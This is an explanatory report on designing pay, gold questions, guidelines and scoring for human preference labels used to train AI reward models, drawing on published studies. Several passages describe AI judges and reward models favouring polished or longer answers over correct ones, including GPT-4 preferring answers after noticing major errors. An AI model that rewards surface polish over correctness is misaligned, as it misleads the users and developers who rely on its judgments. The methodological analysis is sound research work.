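In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, another group of proofreaders could earn the extra $1 only by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers found. Like the proofreaders who were guaranteed the bonus, they found 1.3 more errors than workers with no bonus. But fewer than half of them earned it, so their average payment was 97 cents instead of $1.50. Each additional error found cost about 36 cents with the conditional bonus and 77 cents with the guaranteed one.

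Two further tests varied the threshold for the bonus and its size. Thresholds of 25% and 75% gave similar improvements, although the improvement at 25% could have been due to chance. A threshold of 100% gave no clear benefit, perhaps because some workers gave up. A bonus of five cents had little or no effect. Across the amounts tested, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more errors found, with smaller gains at the higher amounts.

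The size of the bonus helps explain why earlier experiments disagreed. In 2011, Aaron Shaw and colleagues compared 14 incentive schemes. Four tied pay to performance, presenting the money as either a reward or a punishment and judging work by either correctness or agreement with other workers. Most of the schemes made little difference to quality, but Ho and colleagues point out that only three cents were at stake, on a base payment of 30 cents. Yin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found no effect of bonus size, but their bonuses ranged from 4 to 32 times the base payment, so even the smallest may have been large enough. They also found that people worked harder when the bonus rose from one task to the next, and less hard when it fell. A project that starts with a generous bonus and later cuts it may therefore get worse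 work than if it had paid the smaller bonus from the start.

Bonuses also helped only on some tasks. Ho and colleagues found that a bonus made people more accurate at spotting small differences between images, but did not significantly improve their transcription of handwriting or heavily accented speech. People who took longer did better at spotting differences and at proofreading, but not at either transcription task. The handwriting was easy, with 95% accuracy before any bonus. Accuracy on the speech was only 75%, and people probably could not make out the remaining words however hard they listened.

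Raters also have to trust the client to pay. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 73% of respondents said bonuses increased their effort and 49% said the same of higher regular pay, but some added that a bonus motivated them only if the client had a good reputation. One complained that clients could take as long as they liked to pay bonuses.

### How far these results apply to preference labels

None of these experiments measured preference labels, and rating can require more than the careful reading that catches a misspelled word. The false date in the long New Orleans answer looks like any other date, so a bonus that makes raters read more closely will not help them catch it unless it also makes them search.

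*Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* notes that studies of pay and performance need tasks that can be scored objectively, such as ordering images. An annotation project can score judgments about treaty dates this way, but not a choice between two equally accurate answers that differ in warmth. A bonus for the "right" choice between those answers would reward raters for matching the project manager's taste.

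Ho and colleagues recommend a pilot at fixed pay to see whether people who take longer also do better. For preference work, the pilot should use conflict pairs and let raters search. If slower raters are no more accurate on those pairs, they probably lack knowledge or sources, and a bonus is unlikely to help. If they are more accurate, a bonus may help, but this evidence is weaker because the raters who search may be the ones who already know more.

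### Gold questions for preference raters

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models preference labeling as a principal-agent problem, in which a company (the principal) hires a rater (the agent) whose effort it cannot see. The company first announces a contract with a base payment and a bonus. The rater then weighs the money against the work and chooses how much effort to make. Finally, the company estimates that effort from the rater's answers to some gold questions and pays the bonus if the estimate passes a test.

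In the model, raters dislike risk and want extra pay to accept it, so an unreliable test is expensive. Adding gold questions makes the test more reliable, but more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest, because raters adjust their effort. Suppose the pass mark is 75% and a rater wants a 90% chance of the bonus. With 20 gold questions, the rater needs an accuracy of about 83% to allow for bad luck. With 200, between 78% and 79% is enough, so the rater can put in less effort. To keep effort the same, the company has to raise the pass mark as it adds questions.

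Liu and colleagues prove that, under the best contract, the company's loss from not seeing the rater's effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces the formula's value by about 58%. If the rater's effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging it would fall exponentially as n grows.

They draw two criteria for a gold question from this model. Its answer should be certain, because a question that splits careful people evenly cannot distinguish a careful rater from one who clicks at random. It should also resemble the ordinary items, so that raters cannot spot it and save their effort for it.

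They tested the second criterion on the survey platform Prolific. Ninety people each chose the safer of two responses to nine prompts, most of them requests for help with something harmful or illegal. Two of the nine were gold questions, and answering both correctly earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The gold questions looked like all the others for 45 people, while for the other 45 they included an instruction to select a particular response.

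| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven items: people who passed | People who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appearance | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated better raters from worse ones by 11 points, compared with 7 for the instructed ones. With 45 people in each group and only two gold questions per person, the difference could easily be chance, and someone guessing would pass a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred. The test offered everyone the same bonus, so it compares ways of identifying careful raters and does not show that the bonus made anyone more careful. Neither this test nor the crowdwork experiments randomly varied pay to measure its effect on preference labels.

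### Gold items that reward polish

In one version of the model by Liu and colleagues, a rater who makes no effort picks at random. A real rater in a hurry is more likely to pick the better-looking answer, and will be paid for doing so if the gold items are badly chosen.

In the earlier example, a check costs the rater $4 and gives 85% accuracy on any pair. If every item carries a bonus for a correct answer, the bonus needed to make checking worthwhile depends on how many of the items are aligned pairs, as the table shows.

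| Share of aligned pairs | Best score without checking | Score with checking | Bonus needed per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95%, by always choosing the polished answer | 85% | None is large enough |
| 80% | 80%, by always choosing the polished answer | 85% | $80.00 |
| 50% | 50%, by either rule | 85% | $11.43 |
| 20% | 80%, by always choosing the plain answer | 85% | $80.00 |

In the first row, a careful rater who checks earns less than one who reads only the headings, and the project may dismiss the careful one.

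Liu and colleagues' automatic method for finding gold questions could produce such a set. It uses a trained reward model to select the pairs where the model assigns the highest probability to people preferring one answer over the other. A reward model trained on the earlier pilot's labels would assign a probability of 92% for aligned pairs and only 58% for conflict pairs, so this method would select no conflict pairs. Real pairs vary more, and some conflict pairs with glaring errors would be selected, but the set would still lean towards aligned pairs.

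Liu and colleagues report that on most of six datasets, the reward model matched the recorded preference in over 90% of the pairs it was most certain about. This is weak evidence of correctness, since the people who recorded those preferences may have followed the same cues. Having experts review the selected questions, as Liu and colleagues suggest, would catch wrong labels, but the experts could not restore the conflict pairs the method had already excluded.

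If 80% of ordinary items are aligned, meaning the polished answer is also the better one, gold items that match them exactly will be 80% aligned too, and a rater who always picks the polished answer will score 80%. A project can keep this mix but calculate accuracy separately for aligned pairs and conflict pairs, where the polished answer is worse, and base pay on the average of the two. The same rater then scores 50% whatever the mix. The average will be noisy if each rater sees only a few conflict pairs, so the project should wait until a rater has judged at least 20 or so before basing pay on it.

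### Bonuses for agreeing with other raters

Agreement bonuses are cheap because they don't require an answer key. They work best when people who each make an independent effort reach the same correct answer. The proofreading bonus was an agreement bonus because it depended on the errors other workers had found, and an error that several people find is almost certainly real. Shaw and colleagues tested four performance-based schemes, and only punishing people who disagreed with others produced results clearly different from those of ordinary pay.

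On the New Orleans item, however, paying raters to agree can reward the wrong answer. If 70 of 100 raters choose the long answer, and the project pays 50 cents for matching another rater picked at random, a rater earns an average of 35 cents for choosing the long answer and 15 cents for choosing the correct one. A historian who knows the treaty date would therefore earn 20 cents less, on average, by choosing the correct answer.

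Most items are less extreme, but the incentive to check almost disappears. Suppose 80% of pairs are aligned and the other raters are right on 92% of aligned pairs and 58% of conflict pairs, as in the earlier pilot. A rater who always finds the correct answer will match another rater 85.2% of the time, and one who always picks the polished answer will match 82% of the time. If finding the correct answer takes $4 worth of checking, the agreement bonus has to reach $125 an item to cover that, while a bonus for being right would need to be only $20.

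If raters respond by choosing what they expect others to like, agreement and kappa will rise, and the bonus will seem to have worked.

### Raters who pass the work to an AI

A rater can also paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 404 Media, 22 September 2026), contractors who review and rate ChatGPT's responses described colleagues losing their jobs for this. One said it happened "all the time". The contractors work for outside firms such as Mercor, which said it forbids the use of language models and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

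Workers' use of AI to do their paid tasks is not new. Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI* reports researchers' estimate that AI did 33% to 46% of the work in a study of crowdworkers. That estimate is weak evidence of how often preference raters do the same.

Accuracy bonuses may encourage raters to ask a chatbot for its verdict. Suppose this takes one extra minute and raises accuracy from 55% to 80%, while a proper check takes eight extra minutes and raises it to 85%. If the rater's time is worth 50 cents a minute and the rater doesn't fear being caught, asking the chatbot is the best choice for any bonus between $2 and $70 per correct label. The proper check is better only above $70, because it adds five percentage points for another $3.50 of the rater's time. Agreement bonuses are worse, since two raters who consult the same chatbot will nearly always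 agree.

Raters who use AI are difficult to catch. According to Cox, the contractors who review other contractors' work look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast completion. An internal document forbids these reviewers to use AI-detection software, which it describes as unreliable, or to tell the people they review what gave them away. Wording and punctuation are clues only when raters write comments, so when raters just choose between two answers, reviewers have only the timing to go on.

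Gold items can also help catch raters who copy a chatbot's answers. A project could collect conflict pairs that popular chatbots get wrong but a short search can settle. If honest raters get 30% of them wrong, they will make about six errors in 20, while someone copying the chatbot will make close to 20. The project would have to replace the pairs as new models came out, and raters who use a different chatbot might go undetected.

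Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. They doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. The arithmetic mostly supports them. If 5% of labels are random and the rest are 80% accurate, overall accuracy falls to 78.5%. If the 5% come from someone who reverses every judgment, it falls to 77%. Gold items identify both kinds of rater quickly, because random raters score about 50% and raters who pick the worst response score well below that, on aligned and conflict pairs alike.

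## Writing the guidelines

A bonus for accuracy does little for raters who don't know what the project counts as correct. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested instructions and a bonus together. They asked 307 people on Prolific to label 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for someone in a wheelchair. Each person worked under one of three sets of instructions, assigned at random and visible throughout:

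- Standards: a wheelchair user must be able to enter without another person's help.
- Incomplete rules: the entrance must have no steps, apart from a small doorstep or curb where technically necessary, and any ramp must be safe and easy to use.
- Rules: the entrance must have no steps, apart from a doorstep or curb of up to 2 cm, and any ramp must be safe, easy to use and fitted with a handrail.

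Half of the participants could earn £3 on top of the £4.50 base payment by being right on at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen images.

| Instructions | Accuracy | Said the instructions "helped a lot" | Images that gave them trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | 74.9% | 43% | 18 |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | 40% | 16 |
| Rules | 85.6% | 56% | 14 |

Across all three groups, accuracy was 80.1% with the bonus and 78.2% without it. People with both the full rules and the bonus did best, at 86.7%. The bonus made a statistically significant difference only under the full rules. That is weak evidence that it worked better there, but it is plausible because more accurate people have a better chance of earning the bonus. Someone who is right on 85% of images has an 82% chance, compared with 53% for someone who is right on 75%. People who haven't been told that the project requires a handrail also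 can't learn this by looking harder at a ramp.

People took 2.95 seconds per image under the rules and 2.56 under the standards. Over 1,000 images, the rules added about six and a half minutes of work, for a gain of 10.7 points. The bonus added about 11 minutes, plus the money paid out, for a gain of 1.9 points. These figures leave out the work of writing the rules.

The experiment's main weakness is that one of the researchers had labeled the images using the same rules that the best group received. Under the standards, a person could reasonably accept a ramp without a handrail and still be marked wrong. The gap was widest on entrances that the researchers had labeled as not barrier-free, where accuracy was 60% under the standards and 76% under the rules. Laux and colleagues reply that the rules came from German building codes, and that people who had them still made mistakes. The incomplete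 rules barely helped, so the specific criteria probably mattered more than the rule-like form. The result is still useful because raters in an annotation project are supposed to apply the project's own definition. But nothing in the photographs resembled a polished wrong answer, so the experiment measures accuracy and not how much weight raters give to surface features.

### Six clauses

In guidelines for preference labels, six clauses most affect what a rater does when the better-looking answer is wrong. The wordings below are invented, though several of the weak ones resemble published instructions.

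| Clause | Weak wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Choose the more helpful answer. | An answer that gets the main question wrong loses to one that gets it right. |
| When to check | Search if you are unsure. | If the answers disagree on a name, date, number or yes/no, look it up, however sure you feel. |
| Claims that resist checking | Use your best judgment. | If five minutes of searching does not settle it, mark "could not verify" and name the claim. |
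| Extra length | Consider the level of detail. | Credit extra material only if it is true and the user would miss it. |
| Ties | Always pick a winner. | Mark a tie if you have found both answers correct and would be equally happy with either. |
| Reasons | Explain your choice. | Write down the claim that decided it, what you found and where. |

### Which fault matters most

Ouyang and colleagues changed their priorities partway through the InstructGPT project. When labeling training data, raters had to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluations truthfulness and harmlessness came first. The reward model was therefore trained on labels that reflected different priorities from those used to judge the finished model.

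The final instructions also had an exception. Raters were to prefer the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. A rater could use this exception to choose the long New Orleans answer, because one wrong date among several true statements might count as "slightly" less truthful, and the Treaty of Ghent is not a high-stakes subject.

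The HelpSteer3 guidelines, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, close this gap by having raters weigh the impact of errors instead of counting them. In their example, the user asks who won the Euro 2024 football final. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city of the match wrong, while the other gets those details right but names England. Raters should prefer the first because the user asked who won. By the same reasoning, the short New Orleans answer is clearly better. Under the weak wording in the table, a rater could choose the long one simply because it offers more.

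Ranking correctness above formatting protects against polish only if the rater finds the error. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes the earlier HelpSteer2 guidelines, which rank instruction following above correctness, and correctness above formatting and clarity. Under these guidelines, raters should mark an answer "much better" if only that answer is correct, but also if there are "major differences in readability and formatting". A rater who finds the false treaty date in the long answer would mark the short one "much better", but a rater who misses it would think both are correct and could mark the long one "better" or even "much better" for its formatting.

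In one training method that Wang and colleagues tested on the HelpSteer2 labels, a "much better" label counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. A large difference in formatting can then affect the reward model as much as the difference between a true answer and a false one. The HelpSteer3 guidelines kept the formatting clause. A project could instead tell raters that formatting alone never justifies more than "slightly better".

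### When to check

Anthropic's early helpfulness data shows that asking workers to check facts can achieve little. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company's researchers write that they largely let crowdworkers use "their own intuitions" about what was helpful. They hoped that varied data would be as valuable as a smaller set with stricter quality control. They did tell workers that "lying isn't helpful", and on a separate page of advanced instructions they asked workers to fact-check specific claims and warned that the model often invented web addresses.

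The researchers did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, but workers often preferred answers containing links that didn't work, even though clicking a link is about the easiest check there is. Workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. Working conditions, as well as the instructions, may explain these results. Workers had to open another page to read the advice, and about 80% of the data came from people paid by the task, who lost time by following it.

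The HelpSteer2 guidelines more directly tell raters to search the internet when they are unsure whether an answer is correct. But a rater who trusts the firm answer "Before" will not feel unsure, and so has no instruction to search. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, raters "may" use a search engine, which also leaves the decision to them.

The stronger wording depends on a contradiction the rater can see. One New Orleans answer begins "After" and the other "Before", so the rater has to look up the date of the signing, however convincing either answer sounds. This rule misses false claims that appear in only one answer, or in both. A project could also ask raters to check one specific claim that only one of the answers makes, which would take another minute or two.

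### When a claim cannot be checked

Under both sets of HelpSteer guidelines, raters should generally prefer the answer that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. This rule is sensible, but raters can mistake their own uncertainty for uncertainty about the facts. Suppose a third New Orleans answer says historians disagree about which came first. A rater who could not find the date might choose it over the correct answer because it sounds appropriately cautious.

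Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", but they did not test this. For example, when asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

A rater told to "use your best judgment" on the New Orleans item has little to go on except tone and layout. Much like a skip rule, a "could not verify" option keeps the rater's guess out of the data and lets the project send the item to someone who knows the subject. Raters might overuse the option to save effort, so the project should require them to name the claim they could not verify and should include gold items that a short search can resolve.

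### How to treat extra length

Wu and Aji used two AI judges alongside their human raters, and the prompt for the AI judges listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail as criteria. They write that this made a preference for longer answers expected, since detailed answers are often longer. GPT-4, one of the AI judges, rated long answers with several minor errors at 1206 and short correct ones at 1096, which implies that it would choose the faulty answer 65% of the time. It sometimes preferred answers even after noticing major errors in them. Wu and Aji did not test a prompt without "level of detail", so the phrase is only a plausible cause of the preference for length.

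On the New Orleans item, a rater can see at a glance that the long answer has more detail, even without knowing whether any of it is true. Under the stronger wording, the story about Jackson's victory earns no credit because it is false, but a correct explanation of why the armies kept fighting would still earn credit.

Warnings against long answers address a different problem. Ouyang and colleagues told raters that helpful outputs should not be overly long or rambling, but the long New Orleans answer doesn't ramble. The HelpSteer2 guidelines penalize irrelevant extra information, but they also treat incomplete answers as less correct, so a rater could mark down the two-date answer as incomplete.

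Under both sets of HelpSteer guidelines, raters should favour the shorter of two answers only when they are otherwise tied. This avoids a general preference for short answers, which would only replace one surface cue with another.

### Whether to allow ties

Wang and colleagues did not let HelpSteer2 raters mark two good answers as equal, to discourage them from avoiding a choice and make them look closely at small differences. Raters could reject both answers only if both were very bad. Raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness score. The researchers take this as a sign that direct comparison captures finer distinctions than separate scores. It could also mean that the raters shared a taste for one kind of presentation.

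Forcing a choice and then filtering out disagreement can make such a taste look much stronger. The surface weight of 1.06 from the earlier pilot gives each rater a 74% chance of choosing the more polished of two correct answers. If three raters judge each pair and always mark their choice as slightly better, they all agree on about 42% of the pairs. On the rest, the average rating rounds to zero, so the HelpSteer2 procedure removes those pairs from the training data. The polished answer wins in 96% of the remaining pairs.

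Anthropic's advanced instructions told workers to choose one of the middle buttons when two answers were equally good or bad. The researchers then left out every comparison with the weakest level of preference, so the middle buttons worked much like a tie option.

Allowing ties also gives raters a way to avoid checking facts. In the New Orleans case, a rater who has not looked up the date could call the answers equal and move on. The stronger wording therefore allows a tie only after the rater has found both answers correct, and keeps "could not verify" as a separate option.

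### Worked examples

Raters may learn as much from the examples in the guidelines as from the rules. Wang and colleagues published four of the examples they gave HelpSteer2 raters. In two of them, both answers are acceptable but one is preferred. The first compares two explanations of photosynthesis. The preferred one is about twice as long and uses numbered lists and bullet points, and the sample reason for choosing it is its style, formatting and "additional facts". In the second, on renewable energy, the slightly longer answer is preferred, again for its additional information. Both choices may be right, but a rater could easily conclude that longer, more detailed answers are better, even though the written rule is to prefer the shorter answer in a tie.

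In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) measured how far patterns in instruction examples spread into the test questions that crowdworkers wrote for 14 benchmarks. On average, 73% of the examples shared one dominant word pattern, and about 61% of the workers' questions followed the same pattern. For one task about the duration of events, all three examples contained the phrase "how long", as did 88% of the collected questions.

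Some of this could reflect the tasks themselves, so Parmar and colleagues ran a small test in which ten participants wrote questions for two of the tasks, with or without seeing examples. For one task, 68% of the questions followed the dominant pattern with examples and 38% without; for the other, 32% did with examples and 8% without. Writing questions leaves more room for imitation than choosing between two answers, so the effect on preference labels may be smaller.

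Giving more examples does not necessarily help. In five of the benchmarks, all with relatively many examples, workers used the dominant pattern even more often than it appeared in the instructions. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a varied pool. A preference project should also count how often the longer or more polished answer wins in its examples. If the project adds only examples like the New Orleans pair, raters may learn to pick the plainer answer, which would show up as low accuracy on aligned pairs.

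### What written reasons reveal

Wang and colleagues had HelpSteer3 raters justify each preference in 10 to 50 words, then counted how many justifications contained keywords linked to particular qualities. About 49% contained a word linked to correctness, 50% one linked to coherence and 31% one linked to verbosity. These figures reflect raters' stated reasons, which may differ from their actual ones. For example, a rater who picked the long New Orleans answer for its headings can still write that it is more accurate and complete.

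The surface weights calculated earlier from the same project's reward models give some reason for doubt.

| Labels | Reasons containing a correctness word | Surface weight of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 49.4% | 0.76 |
| Science and engineering | 62.4% | 0.71 |
| Code | 55.1% | 1.33 |

The programmers used correctness words more often than the general raters did, but the reward model trained on the programmers' labels followed style far more closely. Keyword counts are therefore a poor substitute for conflict pairs. The two groups judged different prompts, so this result doesn't prove that the programmers' reasons were insincere.

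The keyword list is also broad enough to include "information", so a rater who praised an answer for offering more information would count as caring about correctness. The space allowed also affects how often correctness words appear. HelpSteer2 justifications had no such length limit and were more than twice as long on average, and 68% of them contained a correctness word.

Guidelines can also influence the words raters use to explain their choices, as may have happened in HelpSteer3. The programmers used a word linked to verbosity in 38% of their reasons, compared with 31% for general questions. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction about code comments. The programmers may have paid more attention to comments, or may just have repeated the guidelines' wording.

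Raters' reasons are more useful when they record evidence. A rater could write "more accurate and detailed" about either New Orleans answer, but would struggle to write "signed 24 December 1814, according to the National Archives" without finding the date. An auditor can also confirm the date in seconds. The HelpSteer3 guidelines tell raters to leave out links used for fact-checking, which keeps the text uniform but removes this evidence. A project could collect the links in a separate field.

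### Where better wording stops helping

Raters who are told to ignore tone may not notice when it affects their judgment. A rater who mistakes a confident tone for accuracy will believe they have followed the instruction. An instruction to look up a disputed date is easier to follow, and project staff can check whether raters did it. Some projects go further and replace parts of the guidelines with yes/no questions.

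Strict rules can also produce bad labels. Suppose a project decides that an answer with any false statement loses to an answer without one. One New Orleans answer is the single word "After". The other gives both dates correctly and explains why the armies kept fighting, but gets Jackson's military rank wrong. The rule favours the first answer, although most users would learn more from the second. Adding an exception for minor errors fixes this case but leaves the rater to decide what is minor.

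Laux and colleagues draw on a long debate in law about this trade-off. Rules tend to be worth the effort of writing when cases are frequent and alike, while looser standards suit varied cases and leave room for expertise. Photographs of entrances are much alike, but the prompts in a preference project range from treaty dates to wedding speeches. A project could therefore write firm rules for recurring conflicts, such as contradictory dates or invented links, and leave matters of taste to the rater. It can test each new rule in a randomized pilot with aligned and conflict pairs.

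## Asking for separate judgments instead of one overall preference

When a rater prefers the long New Orleans answer, the label doesn't show whether they chose it for its dates, its headings or its story. A project can ask for several narrower judgments instead. The table shows what six kinds of task might record about that answer, which opens with "Before" and puts the signing a month after the battle.

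| Form | What the rater does | Possible record |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by quality | Scores each quality separately | Accuracy 1 of 5, clarity 5 of 5 |
| Rules | Decides whether the answer broke each rule | "Do not state false dates": broken |
| Error marking | Highlights each error and grades its severity | "the following month": accuracy, major |
| Claim checking | Looks up each factual claim | Battle on 8 January 1815: true. Signing in February 1815: false |
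| Questions written for the prompt | Answers yes or no | "Does it put the signing first?": no |
| Step labels | Judges each step of the reasoning | Date of battle: correct. Date of signing: wrong |

### The unit to judge

A rating for accuracy or clarity covers the whole answer. It is quick to give, but it does not identify any false statements, so nobody can confirm the rating without repeating the rater's work.

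Error marking asks for more specific judgments. Professional translators marked errors for Freitag and colleagues using a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from EU research projects. They read each document in order, with the source text beside the translation. They highlighted each error, chose a category such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and graded its severity. Major errors could mislead the reader, minor errors would be noticed but not mislead, and neutral marks recorded the translator's personal preference. They marked at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe if there were more.

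A major error usually deducts 5 points and a minor one 1, but minor punctuation slips deduct only 0.1, neutral marks deduct nothing, and a segment too garbled to mark deducts 25. Freitag and colleagues tested weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it ranked translation systems consistently while still distinguishing between them. The suggested weight in the general MQM guidelines is 10. Neither number measures how much an error harms a reader, so a project that adapts the method for chatbot answers should set its own weights.

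The MQM guidelines recommend three raters per text and sessions of about 30 minutes, at roughly $1 per segment. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler version in which raters mark errors as major or minor without choosing a category, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. Raters took a median of 29 seconds per paragraph, compared with 38 for MQM, although different people did the two tasks.

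Raters are inconsistent about exactly where errors are. When Kocmi and colleagues had MQM raters repeat their work two months later, the marks overlapped about 29% of the time. Their raters marked 0.53 errors per segment, while an earlier group had marked 3.37 in the same translations. Serious errors are easier to agree on. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a human rater found 47% of the errors in the reference annotations but 65% of the severe ones.

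In claim checking, raters judge each factual statement separately. DeepMind researchers did this for Sparrow, a chatbot that can cite search results. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how some of the researchers looked up the claims in 200 conversations and rated them on a five-point scale from false to true. They ignored Sparrow's own evidence at this stage and judged separately whether it supported the reply. A project that counts claims also needs a rule for dividing sentences. "Negotiators signed the Treaty of Ghent on 24 December 1814" could be one claim, or separate claims about the place and the date.

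In mathematics, raters often judge each step of a solution separately. The raters in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) labeled a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. They saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. In the later phase, they stopped at the first negative step. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a similar shortcut, in which raters find the first significant error and every later step counts as incorrect. If an eight-step solution goes wrong at step 3, steps 4 to 8 are labeled incorrect without anyone having to read them, though some may be sound in themselves.

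### The questions

Glaese and colleagues wanted their chatbot, Sparrow, to be helpful, correct and harmless, and they broke that goal into 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Each rule was short enough to understand without reading the others. A rater saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then recorded whether it had. Raters agreed more about whether a conversation broke any of the specific harm rules than about whether it broke a single general rule against harm (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 compared with 0.37).

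In a separate task, raters judged whether each reply was plausible and, if it came with evidence, whether the evidence supported it, before choosing the best of several replies. The instructions defined "plausible" as reasonable, on topic and possibly true, which also describes the long New Orleans answer. Raters judged 78% of Sparrow's replies with evidence to be both plausible and supported, but Glaese and colleagues point out that such replies are not necessarily correct. Anyone who wants to know whether an answer is true has to ask raters directly and give them time to find out.

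Small differences in a definition can change the labels. The labels in *LeanPRM* (2026), a project on checking mathematical proofs, mark the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a test of such checkers, counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. The researchers suspect this difference explains most of their system's shortfall on ProcessBench, but they have not tested this. Raters who use different definitions will disagree in the same way.

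### Who writes the questions

One set of rules can cover a whole project, so it is worth having specialists write it. Glaese and colleagues drew on published research about online harms and asked a company lawyer about the rules on legal, financial and medical advice. Even so, when raters tried to make the chatbot do anything harmful, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed a kind of harm that no specific rule covered. A project should therefore keep one general question to catch problems the specific rules miss.

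Questions for a single prompt can be more precise, but someone has to write them for every prompt. In *LMUNIT*, Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024) had a language model write them, sometimes after showing it one or two answers to make the questions more specific. Seeing answers first could let surface cues influence the questions. Someone who has just read the long New Orleans answer might ask "Does it explain why the war ended?", which only that answer tries to do. Question writers should decide what a good answer needs before they see any answers.

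### One rater or several

A rater who answers every question reads the pair of responses only once. If reading the pair takes two minutes and each of four questions takes another minute, one rater needs six minutes, while four raters with one question each need 12 in total.

Having one rater score every quality costs less than using separate raters, but it is more exposed to the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality influences their scores for the others. This may explain why the SummEval crowdworkers' scores for different qualities were closely correlated. Long lists of judgments also tire raters. When raters went back over Sparrow's conversations to check every rule, each rater judged at most five rules per conversation.

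Dividing the work among raters can leave some of them unfamiliar with the rules. Many of the people who chose Sparrow's best replies had never worked on its rules, and Glaese and colleagues note that they may have unknowingly picked replies that broke those rules.

If one rater does everything, the factual questions should come first. Kocmi and colleagues had raters mark errors before giving an overall score, so that the errors were fresh in their minds. To check whether raters were paying attention, they replaced parts of some translations with random words. Raters using this method marked 56% of the damaged passages, compared with 76% under the more complex MQM method, but gave the damaged version a lower overall score 86% of the time. The overall score reflected some errors that raters hadn't marked, but it also gives polish another way to influence the result.

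### How the answers become a score

Suppose answer A makes 10 claims, 9 of them correct, and answer B makes 16, 11 of them correct. Checking all 26 would take a rater just over an hour, assuming one claim per sentence and the 2.4 minutes per sentence used earlier. Even if the rater makes no mistakes, the winner still depends on the scoring rule.

| Scoring rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
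| Number of correct claims | 9 | 11 | B |
| Share of claims that are correct | 90% | 69% | A |
| Correct claims minus 0.25 per wrong claim | 8.75 | 9.75 | B |
| Correct claims minus 0.5 per wrong claim | 8.5 | 8.5 | Tie |
| Correct claims minus 1 per wrong claim | 8 | 6 | A |

With a penalty of k for each wrong claim, A scores 9 − k and B scores 11 − 5k. A wins when

$$9 - k > 11 - 5k, \quad \text{that is, when } k > 0.5$$

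B has two more correct claims than A and four more wrong ones, so B scores lower only if the penalty for a wrong claim is more than half the credit for a correct one. If the penalty is smaller, the project rewards B, the longer answer, even though its rater checked everything.

By the same arithmetic, adding a claim that has probability p of being correct raises a language model's expected score when p is greater than k/(1 + k). When k is 0.5, a claim with a 34% chance of being correct raises the expected score, but when k is 4, the chance must be above 80%.

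Scoring an answer by its share of correct claims removes the reward for length but favours short answers, because a single true claim scores 100%. Subtracting points only for errors, as MQM does, gives an empty answer a perfect score unless the rater also marks omissions. Kocmi and colleagues point out that repeating a text with two major errors doubles its penalty from 10 to 20, though its quality has hardly changed. To address this, *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023) divides the penalty by the length of the translation. *xCOMET* (2023) caps the penalty at 25 points, but further errors then don't lower the score. Multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct also favours short solutions. If every step is 98% likely to be correct, a five-step solution scores 90% and a 20-step one 67%.

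All of these rules can also let background facts outweigh the most important error. Suppose a long answer about New Orleans gives eight true background facts but gets the date of the signing wrong, while a short answer gives two dates, both correct. If each true claim adds one point and each false claim subtracts k, the long answer scores 8 − k and the short one scores 2, so the short answer wins only if k is more than 6. As in the guidelines, the comparison should start with the main question and count other claims only if both answers get it right.

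Sparrow's scoring had a similar weakness. To choose among several replies, Glaese and colleagues multiplied a preference score between 0 and 1 by the geometric mean of the estimated probabilities that the reply followed each rule. Suppose a reply has a 5% chance of following one rule and a 99% chance of following each of the other 22. Its geometric mean is 0.87, compared with 0.99 for a reply that is 99% likely to follow every rule. If raters' preferences put the first reply one point above average, it gets a preference score of 0.73 and a total of 0.64. The second reply, if average, gets a preference score of 0.50 and a total of 0.49, so the reply that probably breaks a rule wins. With only five rules, the first reply would total 0.40 and lose, because each rule has more effect on the mean when there are fewer of them.

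### Fine-Grained RLHF

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected separate judgments from raters and used them to train a model. The model's task was to answer questions using supplied Wikipedia passages. They selected 15 crowdworkers after reviewing about 70 attempts at a qualification task.

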